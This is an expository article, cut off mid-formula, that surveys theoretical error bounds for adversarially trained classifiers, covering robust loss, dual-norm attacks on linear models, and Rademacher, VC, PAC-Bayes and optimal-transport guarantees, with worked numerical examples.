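# Error bounds for adversarially trained classifiers with finite data and finite training

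## Robust error, adversarial training and the four gaps a bound must close

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the predicted label. An image classifier trained without it can label almost every test photograph correctly, yet mislabel almost all of them once an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts no person would notice. At each step, adversarial training searches for the small change to each training input that most worsens the current classifier's prediction, then updates the classifier on the changed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that most later theory uses.

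Training uses a finite number of examples and stops after a finite number of steps, but anyone who deploys the classifier cares about how it performs on new inputs. An error bound is a theorem that caps the rate of mistakes on new, attacked inputs, given the number of examples n, the number of training steps K, the size of the attack and some assumptions about the data. Such theorems exist for linear classifiers and some neural networks.

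### Robust error, robust loss and the training loop

An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so the product y f(x), the correct-class score, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The attacker may replace x by any x′ within a distance r, the perturbation radius. The distance is an ℓp norm: ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. The robust error, essentially as Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, define it, is

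robust error = P[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ r has y f(x′) ≤ 0 ],

where the probability runs over new examples from the population. (A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake here.) At r = 0 this is the familiar error rate, and it can only go up as r grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

Gradient methods cannot minimise this quantity directly. It is a count of mistakes, which small changes to the weights usually leave unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss ℓ, a continuous function that falls as the correct-class score rises. The usual choice is the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where log is the natural logarithm, and another is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). The robust loss of an example is the largest value of ℓ(y f(x′)) over all allowed x′. L(f) denotes its average over the population, and L_n(f)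 denotes its average over the n training examples.

Adversarial training tries to make L_n small, which is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For a classifier with weights w, step k of the loop goes like this. For each training example, find the perturbation δ_i of size at most r that gives the current classifier the highest loss at x_i + δ_i (the inner maximisation). Then hold those perturbations fixed and take one gradient step of size α on the weights:

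w_(k+1) = w_k − (α/n) Σ ∇_w ℓ(y_i f(x_i + δ_i)).

The inner maximisation has no closed-form solution for a neural network. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the input leaves the ball, returns it to the nearest point inside.

### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

With a linear score f(x) = w·x, the inner maximisation has an exact answer, and this is the reason so much of the theory starts there. A perturbation δ changes the correct-class score by y w·δ. Hölder's inequality caps the size of that change at ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and one particular δ reaches the cap in the harmful direction. So

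min over ‖δ‖_p ≤ r of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − r‖w‖_q.

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ∞ attack corresponds to the ℓ1 norm of the weights, an ℓ1 attack to their ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ2 attack to their ℓ2 norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) bases its whole treatment of linear classifiers on this duality.

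For w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and r = 0.5, the clean score is 7. Under ℓ∞, the attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.5, which gives x′ = (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 3.5. This matches the formula, since ‖w‖₁ = 7 and 7 − 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. Under ℓ2, the attacker does best to move directly against w, by (−0.3, −0.4), and the score falls only to 4.5 because ‖w‖₂ = 5. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best to lower only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight, by 0.5, and the score falls to 5.

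The loss decreases as the score increases, so the worst loss occurs at the lowest score. The ℓ∞ attack raises the logistic loss of this example about thirtyfold, from about 0.0009 to about 0.030, although the prediction is still correct.

The formula also shows why the training loop may hold the perturbation fixed. In the ℓ2 case, the gradient of the worst-case score w·x − 0.5‖w‖₂ with respect to w is (1, 1) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.6), which is the perturbed input x′. Treating x′ as an ordinary training point therefore gives the correct gradient of the robust loss.

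The robust margin of an example is its smallest correct-class score over all allowed perturbations, here 3.5 under ℓ∞. Its size means little until the scale of w is fixed, because multiplying w by ten multiplies every score by ten and changes no prediction. Theorems for linear classifiers usually fix ‖w‖_q = 1. If every example then has y w·x ≥ γ for some γ > 0 (a hard margin), the robust margin is at least γ − r, and an attacker with r < γ never succeeds. In the example, dividing w by 7 gives a clean score of 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs r = 1 to bring the score to zero.

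The choice of norm matters more as the input dimension d grows. For a linear classifier with weights w, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d times ‖w‖₂, so on an input of 10,000 numbers an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by up to 100 times as much as an ℓ2 attack of the same radius.

### From the training loop to new, attacked inputs

Once training has stopped and returned a classifier ŵ, four things can still make the robust error of ŵ differ from the value reported in training.

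The program reports A_n(ŵ), the average training loss under whatever attack it ran. The optimisation gap is the excess of A_n(ŵ) over L_n(v), the robust training loss of some good reference classifier v. This gap exists because training stopped after K steps. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou (2008) with the observation that a separate optimisation term lets theory cover algorithms that minimise only approximately. For linear classifiers with a convex loss, the gap is fairly easy to control, because a maximum of convex functions is convex and the robust loss therefore has no bad local minima. However, many theorems bound the gap only for the best of the K iterates, not the last.

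A_n(ŵ) may also underestimate the robust loss on the training examples themselves. The attack gap, L_n(ŵ) − A_n(ŵ), is the loss that the attack missed because it did not find the worst perturbation. If an attack in the ℓ∞ example above had stopped at x′ = (0.7, 0.6), the measured loss would have been 0.011, while the true robust loss is 0.030. For linear classifiers, the attack gap is zero when the inner maximisation is solved exactly, which is easy to do. For networks, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes the loss found by an attack as a lower bound on the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found final losses tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks seldom find anything much worse. But they granted that isolated higher maxima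 could exist, and a proof has to account for them.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows how large this gap can be. Under its theorem, training a wide enough network brings the loss under the chosen attack to within ε of the best robust loss available near the starting weights. The result holds for any attack, even one that leaves every input unchanged, in which case it bounds only the ordinary training loss. Closing the gap requires a separate proof that the attack works. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) provides one for a version of PGD on two-layer networks.

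Next comes the step from the training examples to the population. The sampling gap is L(ŵ) − L_n(ŵ). The law of large numbers does not settle it, because training picked ŵ to suit these particular n examples. The usual remedy is to control the gap for every classifier in the class at once, and the usual tool is Rademacher complexity. Give each training example a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ask how well the losses of some classifier in the class can line up with the signs:

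R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σ_i × (loss of f on example i) ].

With the robust loss in the last factor, R is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. A class with a single classifier has R = 0. A class that can produce every pattern of losses 0 and 1 has R = 1/2, since some classifier always puts its losses exactly where the signs are positive. For losses between 0 and 1, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state the bound

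L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2R + 3√(log(2/τ)/(2n)),

which holds for all f in the class together with probability at least 1 − τ. If R = 1/2 the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound is empty.

The last term scales with the largest possible loss. With n = 50,000 and τ = 0.01, it is 0.022 if the loss is at most 1, but the logistic loss has no upper limit until something limits the weights. If the inputs satisfy ‖x‖_p ≤ 1, the weights satisfy ‖w‖_q ≤ 10 and r = 0.1, then the worst score is −11, the worst loss is about 11, and the term becomes 0.24. Bounds of this kind depend on the size of the weights at least as much as on the amount of data.

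The sampling gap also appears in experiments. In 2018 Yin and colleagues cited a residual network on the CIFAR-10 image set with about 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images. Later methods have changed these figures, but Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, still describe an enlarged gap as a common problem in adversarial training. Their bound on the gap, for convex losses, grows with both the perturbation radius and the number of training steps, so training longer may widen the sampling gap even as it shrinks the optimisation gap.

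What remains is the surrogate gap, the loss of precision in turning a bound on the loss into a bound on the error. The simplest way across takes two lines. If an attacker can fool the classifier on an example, then some allowed x′ has y f(x′) ≤ 0, and since ℓ is decreasing, the robust loss of that example is at least ℓ(0). Examples that the attacker cannot flip have a loss of at least zero. Averaging over the population gives L(f) ≥ ℓ(0) × robust error, or

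robust error ≤ L(f)/ℓ(0).

Putting the steps together, for any reference classifier v,

robust error of ŵ ≤ [ L_n(v) + optimisation gap + attack gap + sampling gap ] / ℓ(0).

Suppose the reference classifier has a robust training loss of 0.05, the optimisation gap is 0.03 and the attack gap is 0.02. The trained classifier's robust training loss is then at most 0.10. With a sampling gap of 0.08, its robust loss on the population is at most 0.18. Dividing by the logistic loss at zero, ℓ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, gives a robust error of at most 0.18/0.693, or about 26%.

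Dividing the robust loss by log 2 can greatly overestimate the robust error. Suppose a classifier's robust margin is −10 on 1% of examples and very large and positive on the rest. Its robust error is 1%, but its robust loss is about 0.10, nearly all of it from that 1%, so the formula gives a bound of 14%. The all-zero classifier has a loss of exactly log 2, about 0.693, on every example, and once the robust loss reaches that value the bound allows an error of 100%. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives finer results on how fast the robust error approaches its optimum as the surrogate loss does. But on some noisy data, minimising a convex loss over linear classifiers leads to a poor classifier no matter how small the other gaps are.

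In statistical theory without an attacker, the chain is shorter. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound the excess loss of a trained network by an approximation error (how well the best network in the class can do), an optimisation error and twice a statistical error. The statistical error counts twice because the bound converts between sample loss and population loss for both the trained network and its comparator. In the adversarial chain, the approximation error is part of L_n(v), the loss that remains even for a good reference classifier.

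### The best achievable error and the kinds of label noise

No training method can beat the best classifier in its class, so theorems often compare a method's robust error with OPT, the lowest robust error that any classifier in the class can reach at the given norm and radius. How the guarantee depends on OPT matters a lot. If OPT is 1%, a guarantee of three times OPT allows 3% robust error, while a guarantee of √OPT allows 10%, before any constant factors.

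For linear classifiers, OPT is at most the fraction of wrong labels plus the fraction of inputs near the decision boundary. Suppose a linear classifier w* with ‖w*‖_q = 1 generates the true labels, some of which are then flipped. An attacker can make w* err on an example only if the label is wrong or the input is so close to the boundary that |w*·x| ≤ r. If 5% of labels are wrong and 3% of inputs are that close, OPT is at most 8%.

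Theorems differ in what they assume about the wrong labels. Under random classification noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η. Under bounded (Massart) noise, the flip probability η(x) may depend on the input in an unknown way but never exceeds some η < 1/2. Under agnostic label noise, labels may be wrong in any pattern, and OPT is the only measure of how bad the noise is.

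Bounded noise is harder for algorithms than random flips, even though it can only make labels more reliable. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, explain why. With random flips, the average effect of the noise on each label is known in advance, so a suitable convex loss can correct for it. That correction is unavailable when the flip rate varies from input to input. Their efficient algorithm, which has no attacker to face, reaches an error of η + ε rather than OPT + ε. For example, if half the inputs have clean labels and the other half have a 20% flip rate, OPT is 10% but η is 20%. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, later achieved the same η + ε with about 1/(εγ)² examples at margin γ, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known count for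 random flips.

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) gives an efficient method for learning linear classifiers that are robust to any ℓp perturbation when labels are randomly flipped. Under agnostic noise, efficient algorithms need assumptions about the input distribution to achieve errors close to OPT. Zou and colleagues assume, roughly, that the inputs do not concentrate near any one boundary.

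### Guarantees before training and certificates after it

A theorem of the kind above applies before training. If its assumptions hold, it covers whatever classifier the procedure returns, with high probability over the draw of the data. A certificate is calculated for one trained classifier and a given test input, and proves that no perturbation within radius r changes the prediction. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula is a certificate. For example, it proves that no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 changes the prediction of the classifier w = (3, 4) at x = (1, 1), regardless of the data used to train it.

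Certificates require no assumptions about label noise or margins, and they easily yield bounds on population error. If a program certifies correct predictions on 60% of 10,000 fresh test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the robust error by about 41.5% with 99% confidence. However, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* reports that exact guarantees for ordinary adversarially trained networks take an infeasible amount of time to compute, which is why a separate family of methods trains networks to be easy to verify. Zou and colleagues note that training against a computable upper bound on the robust loss does not guarantee that the resulting classifier will have a useful robust accuracy.

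## Complexity bounds for linear classifiers and deep networks

More data can close only one of the four gaps, the sampling gap. The amount of data needed depends on how rich the class of classifiers is, and an attacker can change that richness. Richness is normally measured by the patterns of predictions the class can produce, but with an attacker it is measured by the patterns of robust losses, and the two measures can differ enormously. For linear classifiers, the difference is small and easy to calculate. For deep networks, valid bounds exist, but most are far above 1 at realistic sample sizes.

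### The VC dimension under attack

The oldest measure of a class's richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in d dimensions (linear classifiers with an offset b, which predict the sign of w·x − b) have VC dimension d + 1. In the plane, for example, straight lines can split three points in every possible way if the points don't all lie on one line, but they can't do this for any set of four points.

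Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the definition to an attacker. Fix some labelled examples. Each classifier then produces a list of zeros and ones, with a one wherever some allowed perturbation fools it. The adversarial VC dimension D is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class produces every such list. They proved that if

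n ≥ C (D log(D/ε) + log(1/τ)) / ε²

for a universal constant C, then the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set has a population robust error within ε of OPT, with probability at least 1 − τ.

For halfspaces, Cullina and colleagues showed that D is still d + 1, whatever the radius and whichever ℓp norm limits the attacker. A short argument shows why the radius drops out. A halfspace is robustly right on example i when its scaled score s_i = y_i(w·x_i − b)/‖w‖_q exceeds r. Take any d + 2 examples. The vectors y_i(x_i, −1) have only d + 1 coordinates, so there are numbers λ_i, not all zero, for which Σ λ_i s_i = 0 whatever w and b are. Flip their signs if necessary so that Σ λ_i ≥ 0. Now look for a halfspace that is robustly right exactly where λ_i > 0. For such a halfspace every product λ_i(s_i − r) is at least zero and some are positive, so Σ λ_i s_i > r Σ λ_i ≥ 0, which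 contradicts the sum being zero. So at least one pattern is always missing. (Constant classifiers, with w = 0, fail for the same reason.)

If an attacker can move inputs without limit along some directions, the dimension falls by one for each independent direction, because the learner cannot use those directions.

This is reassuring about halfspaces, but the bound is too loose to be much use. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have d = 3,072. With n = 50,000, ε would be about 0.72 even if C were 1, so the theorem would allow a robust error about 72 percentage points above OPT. A more careful proof removes the logarithm, which lowers ε to about 0.25, again with C = 1. Yin and colleagues also pointed out that a dimension that doesn't depend on the attacker cannot explain why robust accuracy generalises so much worse than ordinary accuracy in experiments.

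### A class that adversarial training cannot learn

Halfspaces are a favorable case. Cullina and colleagues constructed other classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger than the ordinary one, and some where it is arbitrarily smaller. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows how severe the problem can be when the adversarial dimension is larger.

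Their construction starts with m points far enough apart that the balls of allowed perturbations around them don't overlap. It defines one classifier for every string of m bits. The classifier predicts +1 everywhere, except that for each bit equal to 1 it predicts −1 at a single location inside the corresponding ball. No two classifiers share such a location. Without an attacker, the class has VC dimension at most 1, because two locations can both be labelled −1 only if they belong to the same classifier, and then no classifier labels just one of them −1. But an attacker can move a point to the −1 location in its ball. If the true labels are all +1, the classifier for a given bit string therefore fails on exactly the points whose bit is 1, so the class produces all 2^m patterns of robust mistakes.

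This becomes a failure of learning when the class contains only the classifiers with exactly m weak spots among 3m points. Suppose the data is uniform over the 2m points on which one of these classifiers is perfectly robust. A learner that sees m examples can't tell which of the other points carry data. Any classifier it picks from the class has m weak spots, and even if none of them fall on the examples it saw, about half will fall on other points that carry data. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4 for some choice of the data. Since an error can't exceed 1, the robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which are the figures in the lemma of Montasser and colleagues. By combining such classes for every m, they obtained a single class of VC dimension 1 that can't be robustly learned by picking a classifier from it, however much data is available, even though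 some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return any classifier. An improper learner can trivially solve the example by predicting +1 everywhere, since this classifier has no weak spots but isn't in the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension and any attacker, some improper learner gets within ε of OPT, although the number of training examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

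Adversarial training is a proper learner, because it adjusts the weights of a fixed architecture and returns a network with that architecture. So finite VC dimension alone cannot guarantee that adversarial training generalises, even with unlimited training and exact inner maximisation. Any positive result has to use some further property of the class.

(This is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails on neural networks, since the class is built out of isolated pinpricks. A limit on the weights, together with a demand that robust margins be comfortably positive, rules pinpricks out, and the bounds below for linear classifiers and neural networks rely on limits of that sort.)

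### Linear classifiers: the ordinary term plus a perturbation term

Rademacher complexity measures richness through the size of the weights. Take linear classifiers f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖_s ≤ W, where the norm that limits the weights may differ from the one that limits the attacker. The logistic loss has slope at most 1, and a standard result (Talagrand's contraction lemma) then bounds the complexity of the robust losses by the complexity of the worst-case scores. The dual-norm formula gives those scores exactly, so

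R_adv = E[ max over w of (1/n) Σ σ_i ( y_i w·x_i − r‖w‖_q ) ].

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can bound the two parts separately. The first part is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, R_ord, because a random sign multiplied by y_i is still a random sign.

In the second part the data have vanished. What remains is −r‖w‖_q S/n, where S = Σ σ_i is the sum of n coin flips. When S is positive the best choice is w = 0, and when S is negative it is the w with the largest dual norm. The average of max(0, −S) is half the average of |S|, which is at most √n. Therefore

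R_adv ≤ R_ord + r · max‖w‖_q / (2√n).

Yin and colleagues proved this for ℓ∞ attacks, and Khim and Loh independently obtained a similar upper bound in 2018. Awasthi and colleagues extended it to every ℓp norm and made the dimension factor explicit. A looser form without the 2 in the denominator is also common.

The bound can't be improved by much. Given any draw of signs, choose the w that maximises the ordinary part, and for the opposite draw choose −w. The perturbation terms of the two draws cancel, so on average R_adv is at least R_ord. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that R_adv is at least r · max‖w‖_q / (2√(2n)). Together these put the upper bound within a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.4, of the truth. An attacker therefore never makes linear classifiers easier to learn by this measure. (A lower bound on complexity limits proofs that cover the whole class at once. The particular classifier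 that training returns may still do better.)

The dimension enters through max‖w‖_q. Over all w with ‖w‖_s ≤ W, this maximum is W times the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/p − 1/s). For an ℓ∞ attack on ℓ2-bounded weights, the exponent is 1/2 and the factor is √d, which a weight vector with equal entries attains. For an ℓ2 attack on the same weights, the exponent is zero and the dimension drops out. It also drops out for an ℓ∞ attack if we instead bound the ℓ1 norm of the weights. As a general rule, Awasthi and colleagues recommend bounding the ℓs norm of the weights for some s ≤ q.

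### Numbers for image-sized inputs

Suppose n = 50,000, d = 3,072, pixels lie in [0, 1], the ℓ∞ radius is r = 8/255, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The ordinary complexity is at most the largest ‖x‖₂ divided by √n. An all-white image has the largest norm, √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so the ordinary term is at most 55.4/√50,000 ≈ 0.248. The perturbation term is (8/255) × 55.4/√50,000 ≈ 0.008 in the looser form, and 0.004 with the factor of 1/2.

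The √d factor makes almost no difference here because it also appears in the ordinary term. Pixel values fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 1, the attack fills one of radius 0.03, and the ratio of the two terms reflects the ratio of those radii. The dimension penalty dominates only if the inputs have a small ℓ2 norm while the attacker's ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Rescaling every image to ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 while keeping r = 8/255 reduces the ordinary term to 0.0045, about the same as the perturbation term. But the attacker can then make a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is larger than the norm of any image.

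To get from complexity to robust error, a convenient loss is the ramp loss. It is 1 when the score is zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at some chosen score ρ, and stays there. Its slope is 1/ρ, so with probability at least 1 − τ

robust error ≤ (share of training examples with robust margin below ρ) + 2R_adv/ρ + 3√(log(2/τ)/(2n)).

With R_adv ≤ 0.252, the middle term is below 1 once ρ exceeds about 0.5. If 90% of the training examples have a robust margin of at least 5, the bound with τ = 0.01 is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.02, or about 22%. This guarantee is usable if a linear classifier with unit weights can reach such margins on the data, which the theorem does not show.

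Limiting the ℓ1 norm to ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 makes both terms smaller: the ordinary term is at most √(2 log(2d)/n) ≈ 0.019 and the perturbation term is 0.00007. But the largest possible score also falls, from 55 to at most 1, so whether the ℓ1 limit gives a better guarantee depends on the margins. It gives a much better one if the signal is concentrated in a few pixels, but can give a worse one if the signal is spread thinly across thousands. In their 2018 experiments, Yin and colleagues found that penalising the ℓ1 norm could narrow the gap between the robust error on the training examples and on new data. Later guarantees for data with noisy labels use the same linear bound for the sampling gap.

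### Why depth breaks the calculation

The derivation for linear classifiers relied on a formula for the worst-case score. No such formula exists for a network with several layers, because the worst-case input depends on all the weights at once, through every kink in the activation functions.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, the latest version of work from 2022, explain why the usual proofs fail under attack. Without an attacker, the complexity of a deep network can be bounded by induction, layer by layer. Once the first J − 1 layers are dealt with, their outputs on the n training examples are a fixed set of vectors, and the last layer applies a linear map to them. Under attack, those vectors are no longer fixed. The perturbation that most harms the first J − 1 layers, taken as a network of their own, generally differs from the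 one that most harms all J layers, so the two sides of the induction have different inputs.

Early papers avoided this difficulty by bounding a substitute for the true robust loss. Yin and colleagues used a computable upper bound on the robust loss of a network with one hidden layer, which they got from a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem). Khim and Loh rewrote the network as a tree whose worst case is easier to handle. In 2021, Gao and Wang used the loss under a one-step gradient attack. Xiao and colleagues object that none of these results bounds the sampling gap of the true robust loss, and Awasthi and colleagues had earlier raised much the same objection.

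The objection is stronger against the last substitute than against the first two. A substitute that is always above the robust loss still gives a valid guarantee if training makes it small. The loss under a one-step attack lies below the robust loss, so even when it is small, the loss under stronger attacks may be large. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss directly, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

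### Covering the true robust loss

Xiao and colleagues avoid computing the worst input by using a cover, which is a finite list of classifiers such that every classifier in the class has nearly the same robust losses as one on the list. A short list means low complexity, and Dudley's integral, a standard tool, converts the length of the list into a bound on R.

Building a cover requires showing that two networks with similar weights have similar robust losses, even if their worst inputs are far apart. Suppose the first network has the higher robust loss on some example, and let x* be its worst input. The first network's plain loss at x* equals its robust loss, and the second network's plain loss at x* is at most its own robust loss. So the difference between the two robust losses is no larger than the difference between the two plain losses at x*, which is called an intermediate adversarial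 example.

One example in one dimension has x = 0.2 with label +1, r = 0.5, and two linear classifiers with weights 1 and −1. Their worst scores are −0.3 (at x′ = −0.3) and −0.7 (at x′ = 0.7), which differ by 0.4. The second classifier has the lower worst score, so the comparison uses its worst input, 0.7. The plain scores there are 0.7 and −0.7, which differ by 1.4, more than the difference between the worst scores.

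The rest of the argument needs only a grid of weight matrices. A small change in one layer's weights changes the score at any point by at most the size of the change, times the length of the input, times the norms of the other layers. This bound holds at x* wherever x* is. But the grid has to cover the weights themselves, so its size grows with the number of weights.

Let the network have J layers with weight matrices W_1, …, W_J, N weights in total, and activations such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero). Let M_j bound the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a loss of slope at most 1, the theorem of Xiao and colleagues is

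R ≤ (24/√n) · max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (max‖x‖_p + r) · √(N log(3J)) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_J.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) is √d, as in the linear case, and an ℓ1-type limit on each layer again removes it.

A network for the same images with 100 hidden units and one output has N = 307,300 weights. If both weight matrices have Frobenius norm at most 1, the bound on R is about 4,550. The network's scores cannot exceed about 57, so even if every training example had the largest possible margin, 2R/ρ would be about 159, far above 1.

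Changing the weights doesn't help, because the largest possible score contains the same product of norms, dimension factor and input size as the bound. These factors cancel, so 2R/ρ is at least 48√(N log(3J)/n) for any margin the network could reach. With two layers, bringing this below 1 takes more than 4,100 training examples per weight, or about 1.3 billion images for this small network. The theorem's numerical guarantee is therefore vacuous for any network anyone would train on CIFAR-10, though the theorem does establish how the complexity scales with the norms and n.

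Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same dependence on the input size, the norms and √n, but with no dependence on width or depth. Nobody knows how much of the upper bound's factor √(N log(3J)), which is 742 for the network above, is necessary and how much comes from the proof method. For ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues cite a bound by Golowich and co-authors (2018) that grows only with √J and does not depend on width. For networks that stay close to their starting weights, bounds can avoid depending on the number of weights by using the networks' near-linear behaviour.

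In experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that the product of the layers' norms, divided by the margin, is consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and that larger weight norms go together with a larger robust generalisation gap. The norms may therefore explain part of the gap, but this is only a correlation, and a bound that is hundreds of times too large can't establish the cause.

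### A PAC-Bayes bound with spectral norms

A second family of bounds, from PAC-Bayes theory, depends on how precisely the weights must be specified rather than on a cover of the class. If adding random noise to the trained weights hardly changes the scores, a rough description of the weights is enough, and a classifier with a rough description can't have memorised much about the sample. The bounds make this exact with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the noisy weights is from a distribution fixed before seeing the data.

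*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic lemma, which is due to Neyshabur and co-authors. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than ρ/4 on every input. Then the error is at most the share of training examples with margin below ρ, plus 4√((KL + log(6n/τ))/(n − 1)). The margin is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class.

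The adversarial version they state comes from a 2023 paper by Xiao and co-authors. For ReLU networks with J layers, h units per layer and inputs of ℓ2 length at most B, the robust error exceeds the share of training examples with robust margin below ρ by at most a constant times

√( [ (B + r)² J² h log(Jh) Φ + log(Jn/τ) ] / (ρ² n) ),

where Φ = Π‖W_j‖₂² × Σ ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂². The spectral norm ‖W_j‖₂ is the most that layer j can stretch a vector. The ratio ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂² is 1 if the layer stretches in a single direction and grows as it uses more directions equally.

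This has exactly the form of the bound without an attacker, with B replaced by B + r. An earlier result by Farnia and co-authors had an extra factor, which for a one-step attack is 1 + C with

C = (r/κ) · Π‖W_j‖₂ · (‖W_1‖₂ + ‖W_1‖₂‖W_2‖₂ + ⋯ + Π‖W_j‖₂).

κ is a lower limit on the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With three layers of spectral norm 2, r = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, C is 560, so removing C improves the bound by a factor of several hundred. Removing C also removes the assumption that the gradient has length at least κ, which is awkward because a network that fits its data well has gradients close to zero, so κ must be tiny.

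Does the improved bound fall below 1? Take three layers of 100 units, n = 50,000, and set the unstated constant to 1. Suppose each layer has a norm ratio of 10, and typical margins are a tenth of (B + r) Π‖W_j‖₂, which is roughly the largest output the network can produce. Then (B + r)² Π‖W_j‖₂²/ρ² = 100, the sum of the ratios is 30, and the main term is

√(100 × 9 × 100 × 5.70 × 30 / 50,000) ≈ 17.5.

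The answer is no, by a wide margin. It would take about 15 million examples to get down to 1.

In the best case, each layer of the network stretches its input in only one direction, and the margins on all examples are as large as the norms permit. The main term then drops to about 0.39 if the constant is taken to be 1. But the lemma already puts a factor of 4 in front of the square root, which raises the term to about 1.6. So for three layers of 100 units, the bound is vacuous at this sample size even in a case that no real dataset would produce.

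Jin and colleagues allow the noise in different weights to be correlated, derive a version of the bound that depends on those correlations, and train networks with a penalty based on this version. They report better robustness across several datasets and architectures. A bound can suggest a useful penalty even if it is vacuous, but experiments showing that the penalty works do not make the bound tighter.

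### Any classifier at all: the optimal-transport results

The bounds so far apply to restricted classes of classifiers and grow with the complexity of the class. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) allow any measurable classifier and obtain a bound by changing the attacker. VC theory gives no useful bound for this class, because it can fit every labelling of every sample.

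Their attacker may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty that grows smoothly with distance, for example (distance/r)^a with a > 1. The learner's risk is the error minus this penalty. As a grows, the penalty approaches zero for distances below r and infinity for larger ones, which recovers the attacker with a hard radius of r. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total penalty, describes the best attack and the best defence jointly.

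Their three-class example shows why the hard radius causes trouble. The classes are equally likely and sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move inputs by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, where the learner can only guess, so the best achievable robust error is 2/3. If the third point shifts outwards even slightly, the attacker can no longer make it overlap with the other two, and the best achievable robust error drops to 1/3. A quantity that jumps like this can't be estimated reliably from a sample, because a sample always differs slightly from the true distribution. With the smooth cost, the functions that describe the optimal solution change at a limited rate, and the jumps disappear.

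Under that smooth cost, they prove two central limit theorems. The first concerns the lowest adversarial risk attainable on the sample. The difference between this risk and its expected value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. The variance of that distribution is the variance across examples of the optimal classifier's worst-case loss, net of the attacker's cost. That loss lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and with n = 50,000 the standard error is at most about 0.0022.

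The first theorem is centred on the expected value for samples of size n, which may differ from the population risk by an amount the theorem does not bound. The second is centred on a population value, but requires adding noise to the data first. Both theorems require the optimal solution to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes, under conditions on the data such as each class filling a connected region.

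Their sample-complexity result shows how large the remaining problem can be. The excess risk of the classifier that is optimal for the sample is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, meaning the least average distance one must move probability to turn one into the other. If the data have a finite third moment M₃ and d ≥ 3, the expected excess risk is at most

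20 d · max(2, L) · M₃ · n^(−1/d),

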